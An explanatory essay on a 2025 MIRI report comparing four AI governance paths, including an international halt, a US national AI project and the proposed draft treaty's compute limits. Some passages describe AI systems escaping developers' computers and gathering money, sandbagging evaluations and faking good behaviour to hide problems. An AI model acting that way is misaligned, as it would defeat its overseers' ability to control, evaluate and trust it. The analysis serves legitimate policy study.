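# MIRI's 2025 Comparison of Four Paths for AI Governance

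## The report, its authors and the risks it weighs

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares four ways the world might respond to the development of very powerful artificial intelligence. They published it in May 2025 as members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities, including economic, scientific and military ones. They think companies are on course to build such systems, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s, with little understanding of how the systems work and no robust way to steer them. In their view, the likely result is human extinction. They favour an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous AI development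 and call the other three responses reckless.

### Why MIRI turned to governance

MIRI was founded in 2000 and for most of its history worked on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the objectives that people intend, rather than on treaties or governments. According to Malo Bourgon's strategy update of January 2024, the staff tried from about 2006 to 2012 to build communities of people concerned with threats to human existence. From 2013 they worked on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an idealised reasoning agent would behave, and between 2017 and 2020 they moved to alignment research that involved more engineering. After several years of reconsidering, they made policy and communications their top priority.

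MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains the change in priorities. The staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to stop developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) for a very long time. By May, MIRI (2024) was prioritizing technical governance research, policy and communications over technical alignment research. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the Technical Governance Team as new and said that some alignment research continued, though much less than before.

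MIRI had settled on an international brake more than a year before two of its researchers ranked it against the alternatives, so they began with a preference. They are open about having a favourite, and having one doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Barnett and Scher also write that the report's views are those of the Technical Governance Team, not of MIRI overall. The two seem to differ little in practice. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account of the report that describes the world as of April 2026, ends by stating the same conclusion as MIRI's own. It says that a global halt is the only sufficient response, and that if a halt is politically impossible for now, governments should build the means to halt later.

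The report is written for the US national security community and AI governance researchers, and Barnett and Scher accordingly look at much of the problem from the US government's point of view. They ask how large the American lead over China is, what powers a US president has to stop AI development, and which questions only people inside the US government can answer. When MIRI announced the report, it said the aims were to describe the strategic landscape of AI development and to catalogue the important research questions, of which there are about 400. In the same announcement, MIRI sought someone to lead the team. Barnett and Scher later worked with two other members of the team to draft the kind of agreement that the report recommends, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

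### The four paths

In Off Switch and Halt, countries first build an Off Switch, which is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if they decide to. They may then use it to impose a Halt, a coordinated and enforced global moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment that lasts as long as safety requires, possibly decades.

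In the US National Project, the American government takes increasingly direct control of AI development at home and races to build superintelligence first. It then uses its technological superiority to control AI development elsewhere.

On the Light-Touch path, private companies lead AI development and governments intervene very little, except perhaps to help the companies guard against theft. This is roughly the current arrangement, and MIRI still described it that way in April 2026.

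In the Threat of Sabotage path, great powers (in practice the United States and China) keep AI capabilities low by sabotaging each other's projects or threatening to. Progress stalls even without a treaty, because each government expects its rival to wreck a project that looks too dangerous.

Barnett and Scher took most of this from other writers. The US National Project comes from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Threat of Sabotage is modelled on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime that Dan Hendrycks and co-authors described in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. Barnett and Scher complain that such descriptions are often vague, and they concede that in filling the gaps they may have misrepresented other people's positions. They assess their own reconstruction of each strategy,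 so a weakness they find may come from the reconstruction. They knew of no satisfactory plan for continuing on the Light-Touch path without a major risk of extinction, so they sketched its possible endings themselves.

The authors also warn that the four paths are illustrations, not forecasts, and that reality will probably be some mixture of them. Several measures belong to more than one path. Export controls on AI chips, for instance, would help the United States keep a lead in a race, and would also make a later moratorium easier to enforce, since fewer countries would have the hardware to break it. Much of the discussion of the US National Project also applies to weaker forms of government involvement, such as a partnership between the state and a private developer.

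### The four risks

Barnett and Scher judge each path by how much it exposes the world to four kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, misuse, war and lock-in.

Loss of control is the risk the authors fear most. They use the phrase for AI systems disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that people do not share, which could include killing everyone. Humanity would lose its ability to influence the future for the better, which is a much larger loss than an operator losing control of one system. An AI that copied itself out of its developer's computers and began to gather money would be an emergency, but people might still shut it down and learn from the episode. The authors see loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. This depends on their view of how hard alignment is, and they mostly refer readers to earlier papers for that.

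Misuse means catastrophic harm that people cause with AI, deliberately or by accident. The usual example is a terrorist group that gets expert help from AI with a biological weapon.

The report uses "war" to mean a conflict between great powers over AI that does catastrophic harm, whether or not it is fought with AI weapons. One example is a Russian threat of nuclear war if the United States attempts an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

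Lock-in means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, as in a stable global dictatorship. It counts as a catastrophe even without mass death, because the people living under it could not undo it.

The authors list economic gains and social disruption among the advantages and drawbacks of the paths, but their risk ratings, which run from low to high, cover only the four catastrophes. Reducing the risk of one catastrophe can increase the risk of another. If one government holds all the advanced AI, terrorists will find it harder to get, but that government will find it easier to make its own rule permanent.

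### What makes the risks worse or better

Barnett and Scher say that racing, proliferation and dangerous new technology make these risks worse. Racing is the rush by states or companies to build powerful AI for geopolitical, military or commercial reasons. A developer in a race has less time for caution and alignment research, and is more likely to miss signs of danger.

Proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors, gives terrorists and hostile states new tools. It also increases the number of groups that can do frontier research, all of which any coordinated pause has to include. The authors therefore treat the spread of any AI system that could help with AI research as dangerous, even if nobody could make a weapon with the system.

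The category of dangerous new technology covers technologies that advanced AI might help invent before the world is ready for them. The report's examples are nanotechnology and weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence.

They list global cooperation, security, the ability to slow down or halt, and alignment research as protections against these risks. Countries that cooperate can avoid racing and share the benefits of AI. Security protects a developer's methods and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) from theft. A theft would itself be proliferation, and it would intensify the race by letting more competitors reach the frontier. To halt development, governments need a way to impose restrictions and, ideally, to verify that others obey them. Alignment research helps if developers come to understand their systems well enough to shape the systems' goals.

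These factors don't all help on every path. Threat of Sabotage, for example, needs security that keeps out terrorists but lets rival governments see in, so very good security could undermine it. The ability to halt is also the defining feature of the path that the authors prefer. A reader who doubts that governments can be trusted with such a power, or that a halt would make anyone safer, will disagree with the authors about this factor before they rate any path.

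### Four terms

The rest of the argument depends on a few technical ideas, mainly because every path except the loosest version of Light-Touch requires someone to monitor or restrict AI projects.

Compute means both the specialised chips that developers use for AI and the amount of calculation those chips perform. Ten thousand chips running for one month do as much calculation as one thousand identical chips running for ten months, so a limit on compute must account for time as well as hardware. Governments find compute convenient to control because advanced training takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide and easy to count, and only a few companies make the best ones. Barnett and Scher caution that this may not last.

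Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques that significantly raise AI capabilities or cut the compute they need. If they leak, they can weaken an international agreement that limits compute. Suppose a company discovers how to train the same model with half the calculation, and an agreement lets anyone run up to 10,000 chips without inspection. Once the method leaks, 10,000 chips can do what used to take 20,000, so the same limit is twice as permissive. The authors think developers probably neglect protecting such secrets even more than they neglect protecting model weights.

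Breakout time is how long an actor needs to reach a prohibited AI capability or activity once it starts trying. If a country could secretly build a data centre and fill it with chips in four months, and inspectors came every six months, it could finish between inspections. Algorithmic secrets can shorten breakout time by making a smaller data centre sufficient. Dismantling chip factories lengthens it. Among other questions, Barnett and Scher ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

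A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that no other actor can effectively challenge its holder. Weapons designed with the help of AI that could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could strike back would probably be enough, but an AI model a few months better than anyone else's would not. The US National Project aims for such an advantage, and fear of a rival gaining one is one motive for sabotage.

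### How one path turns into another

Barnett and Scher include a diagram that roughly maps how AI governance might move between the four paths, and they describe many of these moves in the text. A Light-Touch world may turn into a US National Project once officials understand what AI means for military power. Light-Touch could also lead to an Off Switch, perhaps after a warning shot, an AI emergency that makes the world much more aware of the risk. Threat of Sabotage could arise from either Light-Touch or a US National Project as rival governments become alarmed, provided AI projects are insecure enough to sabotage.

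From there, the scenarios mostly move towards some kind of halt. Rivals who wanted to make mutual sabotage more stable would have to let each other monitor their projects and might have to give up hardware, which would make their arrangement much like an Off Switch. The leaders of a US National Project might decide that continuing was too dangerous and turn to a Halt. The authors leave largely open what might follow a Halt, but they mention a single cautious scientific project run by many countries, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN.

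Barnett and Scher deliberately leave out of the tree every branch on which the world suffers a catastrophe. The tree therefore shows which routes exist, but not how likely anyone is to survive them. For the US National Project alone, they list seven kinds of failure, many of them catastrophic, from the spread of dangerous capabilities to an authoritarian seizure of power. To get from that project to a Halt, its leaders would have to notice the danger in time, give up what they had been racing for, and persuade or compel other countries to stop as well.

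MIRI considers the danger of authoritarian lock-in more severe if a Halt follows an American victory in the race than if countries build the Off Switch together beforehand. After an American victory, one country would hold unchecked power over all the others.

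## The case for an off switch and a global halt

Barnett and Scher favour a Halt, but in May 2025 their main, more modest request was that humanity "preserve the option to halt". The Off Switch is that option, so even a government that hopes never to use it could help build it.

### Why the capacity comes first

In 2025 MIRI saw too little agreement about the danger, and too little political will, for a Halt. It thinks building the capacity for one should be uncontroversial, because doing so doesn't oblige anyone to shut anything down or accept a particular estimate of the risk. A US president who decided tomorrow to stop AI development worldwide would need to know where the chips are, which laws allow an order to switch them off, and how to tell whether China had done the same. MIRI thinks this infrastructure could take years to build.

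Delay also makes a halt harder to enforce. If governments act before anyone has trained a dangerous system, they mainly have to control training, which needs large concentrations of chips. Once such a system exists, Scher and colleagues point out, they also have to control inference (running the finished model), which requires more invasive monitoring. A system that could automate much of AI research would raise the same problem, because it could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware.

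Barnett and Scher imagine an Off Switch with several levels, which would differ in how long restrictions last and which activities they cover. Stopping terrorists from misusing a model might require a different level than stopping a rogue AI system. A minimal version might work only inside the United States.

This flexibility is part of the Off Switch's appeal to people who doubt that AI systems will ever turn on their makers. They may still worry about terrorism, powerful models reaching hostile states, or AI upsetting the military balance. To deal with any of these, governments would have to monitor frontier projects, evaluate what the models can do and sometimes enforce restrictions. MIRI concludes that many sceptics about misalignment should want an Off Switch too.

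That argument is stronger for some parts of the Off Switch than for others. Someone who fears only bioterrorism has good reason to want model testing, secure weights and a quick way to shut down a data centre, but much less reason to want a system that could halt the whole field for decades. Yet Barnett and Scher regard the capacity for a sustained halt as the key to the Off Switch's success. They note that many people already support emergency measures, but they consider those measures insufficient.

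The design of the off switch was still sketchy in May 2025. MIRI had not decided whether the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries would control it. It also had not settled when to use the switch, since false alarms would be damaging and, in its view, acting too late would be fatal. It expected the hardest task to be persuading the people with the power to build the switch.

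### Acute risk mitigation

Barnett and Scher divide a Halt into three stages. The first, acute risk mitigation, is the response to an emergency such as the escape of a misaligned AI system. It is meant to limit the immediate harm and then change how the world governs AI, rather than only fix the system involved. The world could skip this stage by halting before any emergency, and MIRI warns that a calamity may come without a warning shot.

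*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists some tools for responding to a rogue AI system. Responders would trace the system to physical machines, perhaps through its IP address, and switch them off. Identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms would make it harder for the system to rent computers or earn money. Circuit breakers in stock markets and power grids would limit cascading failures.

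Shutting the system down would be fairly straightforward technically if it were confined to data centres. MIRI doesn't know whether a shutdown would be feasible if the system had spread to personal computers. The last resorts it suggests for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. A society that had to choose between those options would already be in a disaster, which helps explain why MIRI would rather stop earlier.

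Governments and AI companies would have to prepare most of their emergency response in advance. They would need an agreed plan, several independent ways to shut off a data centre, and a system for reporting incidents. Barnett and Scher also suggest screening for dangerous pathogens and joint exercises among the leading cyber-defence institutions of different countries.

### A short-term pause

The next stage is a pause of months to years, meant to stop dangerous development quickly, with whatever means are at hand, while governments build the institutions for a longer halt. They would restrict access to chips, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets from theft, and agree on which activities to prohibit. They would also need a way to check suspicions. If cheap monitoring raised an alarm, they could follow up with a more expensive and reliable method, such as sending in inspectors or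 reviewing a data centre's logs.

Before the pause begins, officials should know where the large data centres are and what legal powers they can use. They also need contacts in rival governments who can help calm a crisis. The authors worry that a longer moratorium could gradually become harder to achieve, for instance because chips have spread to more countries or the public has turned against the policy.

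The United States could pause first without foreign consent, and most frontier development takes place there. The sacrifice would also signal that Washington takes the danger seriously, and American negotiators could use the country's lead to seek a wider agreement. If the lead is small or gone, though, China has to pause at the same time. Barnett and Scher left the choice open in May 2025 and raised the possibility that the United States might force other countries to halt first.

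Scher and colleagues at MIRI later estimated that a pause by the United States alone might last roughly six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. Six months is very little time to negotiate arms control. The 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent talks. If these estimates are right, an American pause could start negotiations but would probably end before they finished. MIRI's 2026 summary accordingly describes an international pause as likely both safer and more politically viable than a domestic one.

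### A long-term moratorium

The last stage could run for years, decades or centuries. It is meant to give researchers time to solve the technical problems of AI safety, including some that the authors think nobody has identified yet. It would also give societies time to prepare for disrupted labour markets and new weapons.

The moratorium would need global enforcement and institutions that survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher want it to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 after a change of president. Governments could share the benefits of existing AI to keep countries in the moratorium. Barnett and Scher expect much of the detailed preparation to happen during the short-term pause, when far more people would be working on it.

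Many uses of AI would remain legal. MIRI mentions narrow systems for problems in biology and medicine, and expects more uses to be permitted as scientists understand AI better. It also asks whether manufacturers could make chips that run finished models but can't train new ones, which would allow wide access to safe systems.

Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want to be able to sustain a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments could always end a long halt early. They object to having AI systems do the alignment research to shorten the wait, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem and building more capable ones brings back the danger. They accept that such a plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it an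 irresponsible gamble.

The Halt could end when humanity has "justified confidence" that further development won't cause a catastrophe. The draft agreement suggests what that might require: an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The drafters leave the details open to debate. There is no agreed test for a research programme to pass, and Barnett and Scher say the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known problems. A government that joins a Halt therefore can't know whether the delay will last ten years or a hundred.

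### Why compute is the main lever, and how it weakens

Every stage relies heavily on control of chips, partly because so few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used in them. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-speed memory the chips also need.

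MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably locate chips already in use if they are in data centres with the computing capacity of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It is unsure about sites with the capacity of 1,000 H100s, and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Controls on computing power become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

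Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips today and that its duration stays the same. After three years, the run would need about 370 chips (10,000 ÷ 3³) if efficiency tripled every year, or about 46 (10,000 ÷ 6³) if it improved sixfold every year. Intelligence services could probably find the original site, but they might well miss either of the smaller ones. If the trend continued, the same run would fit on 16 chips after a little under six years at the threefold rate, or about three and a half years at the sixfold rate.

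Real progress is less regular than this. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. A similar jump during a Halt might come with little warning. Progress could also slow if researchers need many chips for their experiments, or if good ideas become harder to find. Barnett and Scher list both possibilities as open questions.

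Compute controls could also weaken if developers spread a training run across many small sites or if countries build their own chip industries. Modifying a finished model or giving it more computing time per question might produce dangerous capabilities, and a limit on initial training would not prevent this.

### Controls on research and longer breakout times

A limit on chips becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so Scher and colleagues also want governments to slow algorithmic progress. Governments might restrict the publication of the most dangerous algorithmic insights and require companies to guard them. One American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment someone thinks of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they defend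 it here because AI capabilities grow through both hardware and algorithms.

A related measure is to steer experts away from the restricted research. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, which makes it feasible to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Governments could also offer them other work, as the United States and its partners did for Soviet nuclear scientists. Tracking what thousands of scientists are working on would still be a serious intrusion, even with the non-invasive methods that Scher and colleagues prefer.

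Governments can also lengthen breakout time, most drastically by dismantling the chip supply chain. A country that wanted to break the Halt would then have to build a chip industry before it could build a data centre. MIRI estimates that this might take a decade or more if existing chips were gone too, which would give other countries plenty of time to react.

### The precedents and their limits

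Barnett and Scher offer two examples of countries giving up a harmful technology together. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, including their development, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out substances that deplete the ozone layer.

MIRI concludes that these precedents are weaker than it would like, and doesn't claim that either is a close match. The technologies in such cases often had only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before the point where progress must stop. A Halt may also need more monitoring, because the same data centres can serve harmless and dangerous purposes.

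Scher and colleagues rely more on nuclear treaties for their draft agreement, but they caution that a precedent shows only that countries can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. A similar record would be a failure for a Halt, since Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built by anyone could end humanity.

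### An inventory of tools

The July 2025 paper *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists 35 interventions for putting this idea into practice. Barnett and colleagues sort them into six groups: locating chips, controlling chip factories, monitoring compute, monitoring AI projects by other means, limiting proliferation, and overseeing research. They also distinguish the ability to restrict training from the abilities to restrict inference and post-training (further training after a model's initial run). Which of these abilities a government needs depends on how far AI has advanced.

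The paper rates each intervention for technological readiness. Fifteen get a high rating, meaning they face no technical hurdle. Twelve are medium, and the eight rated low lack even a working prototype. The low group includes several of the less intrusive methods, such as chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. Inspections, espionage and tracking researchers are ready now. A Halt that began soon would therefore have to rely more on people monitoring other people than MIRI might wish. The ratings are preliminary and don't cover whether a legislature would approve the measures.

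Barnett and colleagues also describe two plans of their own. Under "Last-minute Wake-up", leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then impose global compute monitoring and ban some research.

The "Chip Production Moratorium" would stop the manufacture of new AI chips. The paper cites forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so much of the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Rival governments could easily check that the factories had closed. The authors suggest the moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research.

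A production ban could gain decades only if research slowed sharply once the supply of new chips stopped. If methods instead kept improving threefold a year, existing chips would be about 59,000 times as useful for training after ten years. By November the team was treating research restrictions as necessary.

### The draft agreement

The draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published that month is the most concrete version of the Halt. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform, and sets the following limits.

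| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
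| Keeping AI chips together or networked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for training a model is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but nobody could make large changes to them. The drafters would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

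A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, the set would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. A secret project on unmonitored chips would therefore be possible but slow. But if research continued and brought a threefold improvement in a year, the same chips could then match that two-year run in eight months.

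Countries would have 120 days to find all larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them, updated at least every 90 days. Private companies could still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would help show that nobody was using the chips for prohibited training. If the monitors couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chip factories could keep working under supervision, and sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial.

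The research rules cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and advances in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under supervision. The draft also prohibits funding, publishing or teaching banned research. It encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could authorise exceptions to the training limits for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

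An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would supervise the technical body. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the body's decisions. The body's director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks against anyone credibly trying to build it.

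The drafters decided against having the world's AI hardware dismantled, although dismantling it would have lengthened breakout time. They wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they think monitoring can catch cheating in time. They admit that they may have struck the wrong balance, and that a shift towards methods that need less compute would undermine the plan.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections leak secrets. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. Barnett and Scher had earlier hoped that a multilateral treaty with the same obligations for everyone would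 keep the Off Switch out of authoritarian hands. The draft only partly meets that hope, because all members would accept the same limits on training, but two governments would initially run the system and everyone else would follow their decisions.

### From keeping the option to using it

The drafters don't expect countries to adopt all this at once. MIRI's May 2026 summary of the agreement describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would start by tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. Binding limits would follow once the two countries had tested ways to verify them. The early steps would amount to building an Off Switch, even if the governments taking them had not accepted the case for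 a Halt.

By April 2026, MIRI had shifted its emphasis and was calling for the Halt itself as the only sufficient response, with the Off Switch as the first step if a Halt wasn't yet politically possible.

MIRI's belief had hardly changed, but it was now asking for more. An Off Switch presented as an option could attract people who expected never to use it. Supporting it as the first step towards a halt is a bigger commitment for sceptics, because they now know that its designers want to use it.

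## The case for a US national project and the report's objections

Advocates of a US National Project doubt that a halt would hold, because if governments sign a treaty and one of them cheats, the cheater, which may be a dictatorship, gets superintelligence first. They would rather the United States and its allies build superintelligence first and then set the rules.

### The advocates' argument

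Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays from June 2024. In his plan, the United States first secures its lead by guarding its AI laboratories and chips. It then builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental work, and uses it to do AI research. He expects vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The United States then uses the decisive strategic advantage from those systems to stabilise the world. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

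The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* explains how better AI would turn into military power. Billions of automated scientists and engineers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. In a ground war that lasted 100 hours, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

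Aschenbrenner fears what a dictator would do with such power. Past dictatorships ended partly because soldiers mutinied or people rebelled, and a robotic army and police force would do neither. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and prefers democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes.

He also has a safety argument. He expects serious trouble controlling superhuman systems, and thinks developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their compute to alignment research. He thinks they could do this with a two-year lead but wouldn't dare with a lead of two months.

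Aschenbrenner argues that an AI treaty would be unstable. The arms control of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead through a secret crash programme. This objection is strongest against a treaty signed when superintelligence is only months away, but the Halt is meant to begin earlier and to lengthen breakout times.

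Once an American victory was clear, he would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on proliferation and common safety rules in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries received help with civilian nuclear technology and American military power backed the bargain.

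### Where the sources differ from the composite

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially backed the idea in 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. A plan to build superintelligence and then control everyone else's AI goes much further than this recommendation to acquire AGI.

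Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) fits the case for a national project less closely. Barnett and Scher read it as a proposal to use a strong military lead to bring other countries into agreements. They also cite it when describing how the Light-Touch path might end, with private companies in charge. The essay supports the goal of a democratic lead more than it supports a government takeover of the laboratories. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance, Amodei defended export controls on chips as a way to keep democratic nations, in the plural, at the forefront.

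Aschenbrenner also writes of an alliance of democracies. In the report's more unilateral composite, Washington quashes competing projects, may force other nations into an American-led regime, and perhaps imposes its values on them. A coalition would at least have members who could object. Still, a promise of non-interference from a government that can destroy other countries' nuclear forces depends entirely on that government keeping its word, and the composite fairly represents how much power the plan would concentrate.

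### Seven ways to fail

Barnett and Scher put the seven failures in roughly chronological order, and any one of them would keep the project from its goals.

The US lead might be insufficient, and China might overtake it. Aschenbrenner takes this risk as seriously as his critics do. China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thought a spy could convey the key algorithms in a one-hour call. Washington might also misjudge its lead, because developers can make a model underperform on tests or hide its abilities behind a password, and nobody knows how to establish the most that a model can do. American officials could therefore race against a rival that was far behind, or relax when one was about to pass them.

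The US lead over China looks larger in compute than in AI models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes a substantial democratic lead in compute, which the company credits to innovation and export controls. An analysis it cites estimates the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Yet Chinese laboratories' models remain close to the frontier. Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and to Chinese companies' use of American compute through data centres abroad. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and campaigns for stricter controls, so it has an interest in this explanation. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind to threaten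 Western dominance.

Scher and colleagues put the length of an American pause at six months, well short of the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants. The compute lead may matter more once AI systems do the research, because the side with more chips can run more AI researchers, and a small lead in models could grow quickly. But that growth would come during the intelligence explosion, when the project would most need to slow down.

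**Proliferation.** Dangerous capabilities might reach terrorists or hostile states. Aschenbrenner gives the example of North Korea, which the US government says has a bioweapons programme but limited ability to engineer organisms genetically. Stolen superintelligence might remove that limit. Barnett and Scher count limited proliferation among the project's advantages, but it depends on much tighter security. So far the government has not responded as Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that commercial deals and looser export controls depart from the security response Aschenbrenner predicted.

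**War.** A project that aims at military dominance gives its rivals a reason to attack before it succeeds. They might begin with sabotage, which is the basis of another of the four paths. Aschenbrenner describes the same incentive, predicting a short period in which a country can still disable an enemy's data centres, after which it may be behind permanently. He hopes the offer of a deal will prevent a last-ditch attack, but he would make the offer when it was clear that the United States would win, and by then its rivals would be running out of time to strike.

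Barnett and Scher say the risk of war may be small, either because the taboo against it is strong or because American secrecy keeps China from knowing how advanced the project is. They leave the question open.

**Hardware or software limits.** The project might need more chips than the United States owns. Automated research might bring diminishing returns, ending the feedback loop, or today's methods might never reach human-level intelligence. This is the mildest failure on the list, because a project that stalls before building anything very powerful wastes money but doesn't necessarily kill anyone. An early stall also looks less likely than it did. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The feedback loop could still stall before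 it reaches superintelligence.

**Misalignment.** Barnett and Scher write that developers could lose control of the systems either because alignment is too hard to solve in time, or because a hurried project fails at it even though it is fairly easy. The danger is greatest when automated researchers design new systems faster than people can check them. An advanced system might also fake good behaviour well enough to hide problems from its developers. Barnett and Scher conclude that a racing project would solve only the easiest problems.

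Some supporters of racing accept much of this. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University that argues for a "Free World" victory, acknowledges that existential risks remain for any winner. Aschenbrenner considers alignment difficult but probably doable. Much of the dispute is over how long alignment will take, since a two-year lead would be ample if the remaining problems take one year to solve but nearly useless if they take twenty.

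**No decisive strategic advantage.** The United States might build an obedient superintelligence and still be unable to disarm its rivals. A few surviving submarines would be enough for nuclear retaliation. Adversaries might also stop the United States from building new weapons, or the technology needed to secure the world might be impossible.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) presses this point against Amodei. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says advocates assert without demonstrating that a lead in AI models becomes military domination. He asks why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should suddenly stop mattering. He also asks why, if AI does become powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it.

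If his doubt is justified and superintelligence doesn't confer decisive power, the American project fails, but a Chinese superintelligence would also be less threatening, so there would be less reason to race. The advocates' case depends on the technology being overwhelmingly powerful, and losing control of it would be worst if it were.

**Governance failure.** Barnett and Scher warn that someone might use the AI to seize power, or that leaders afraid of abusing it might never use it. The measures needed to secure the world might also be too invasive for the public to accept. The United States would probably have to monitor laboratories in other countries, perhaps with AI-enabled surveillance, to keep everyone else from building superintelligence.

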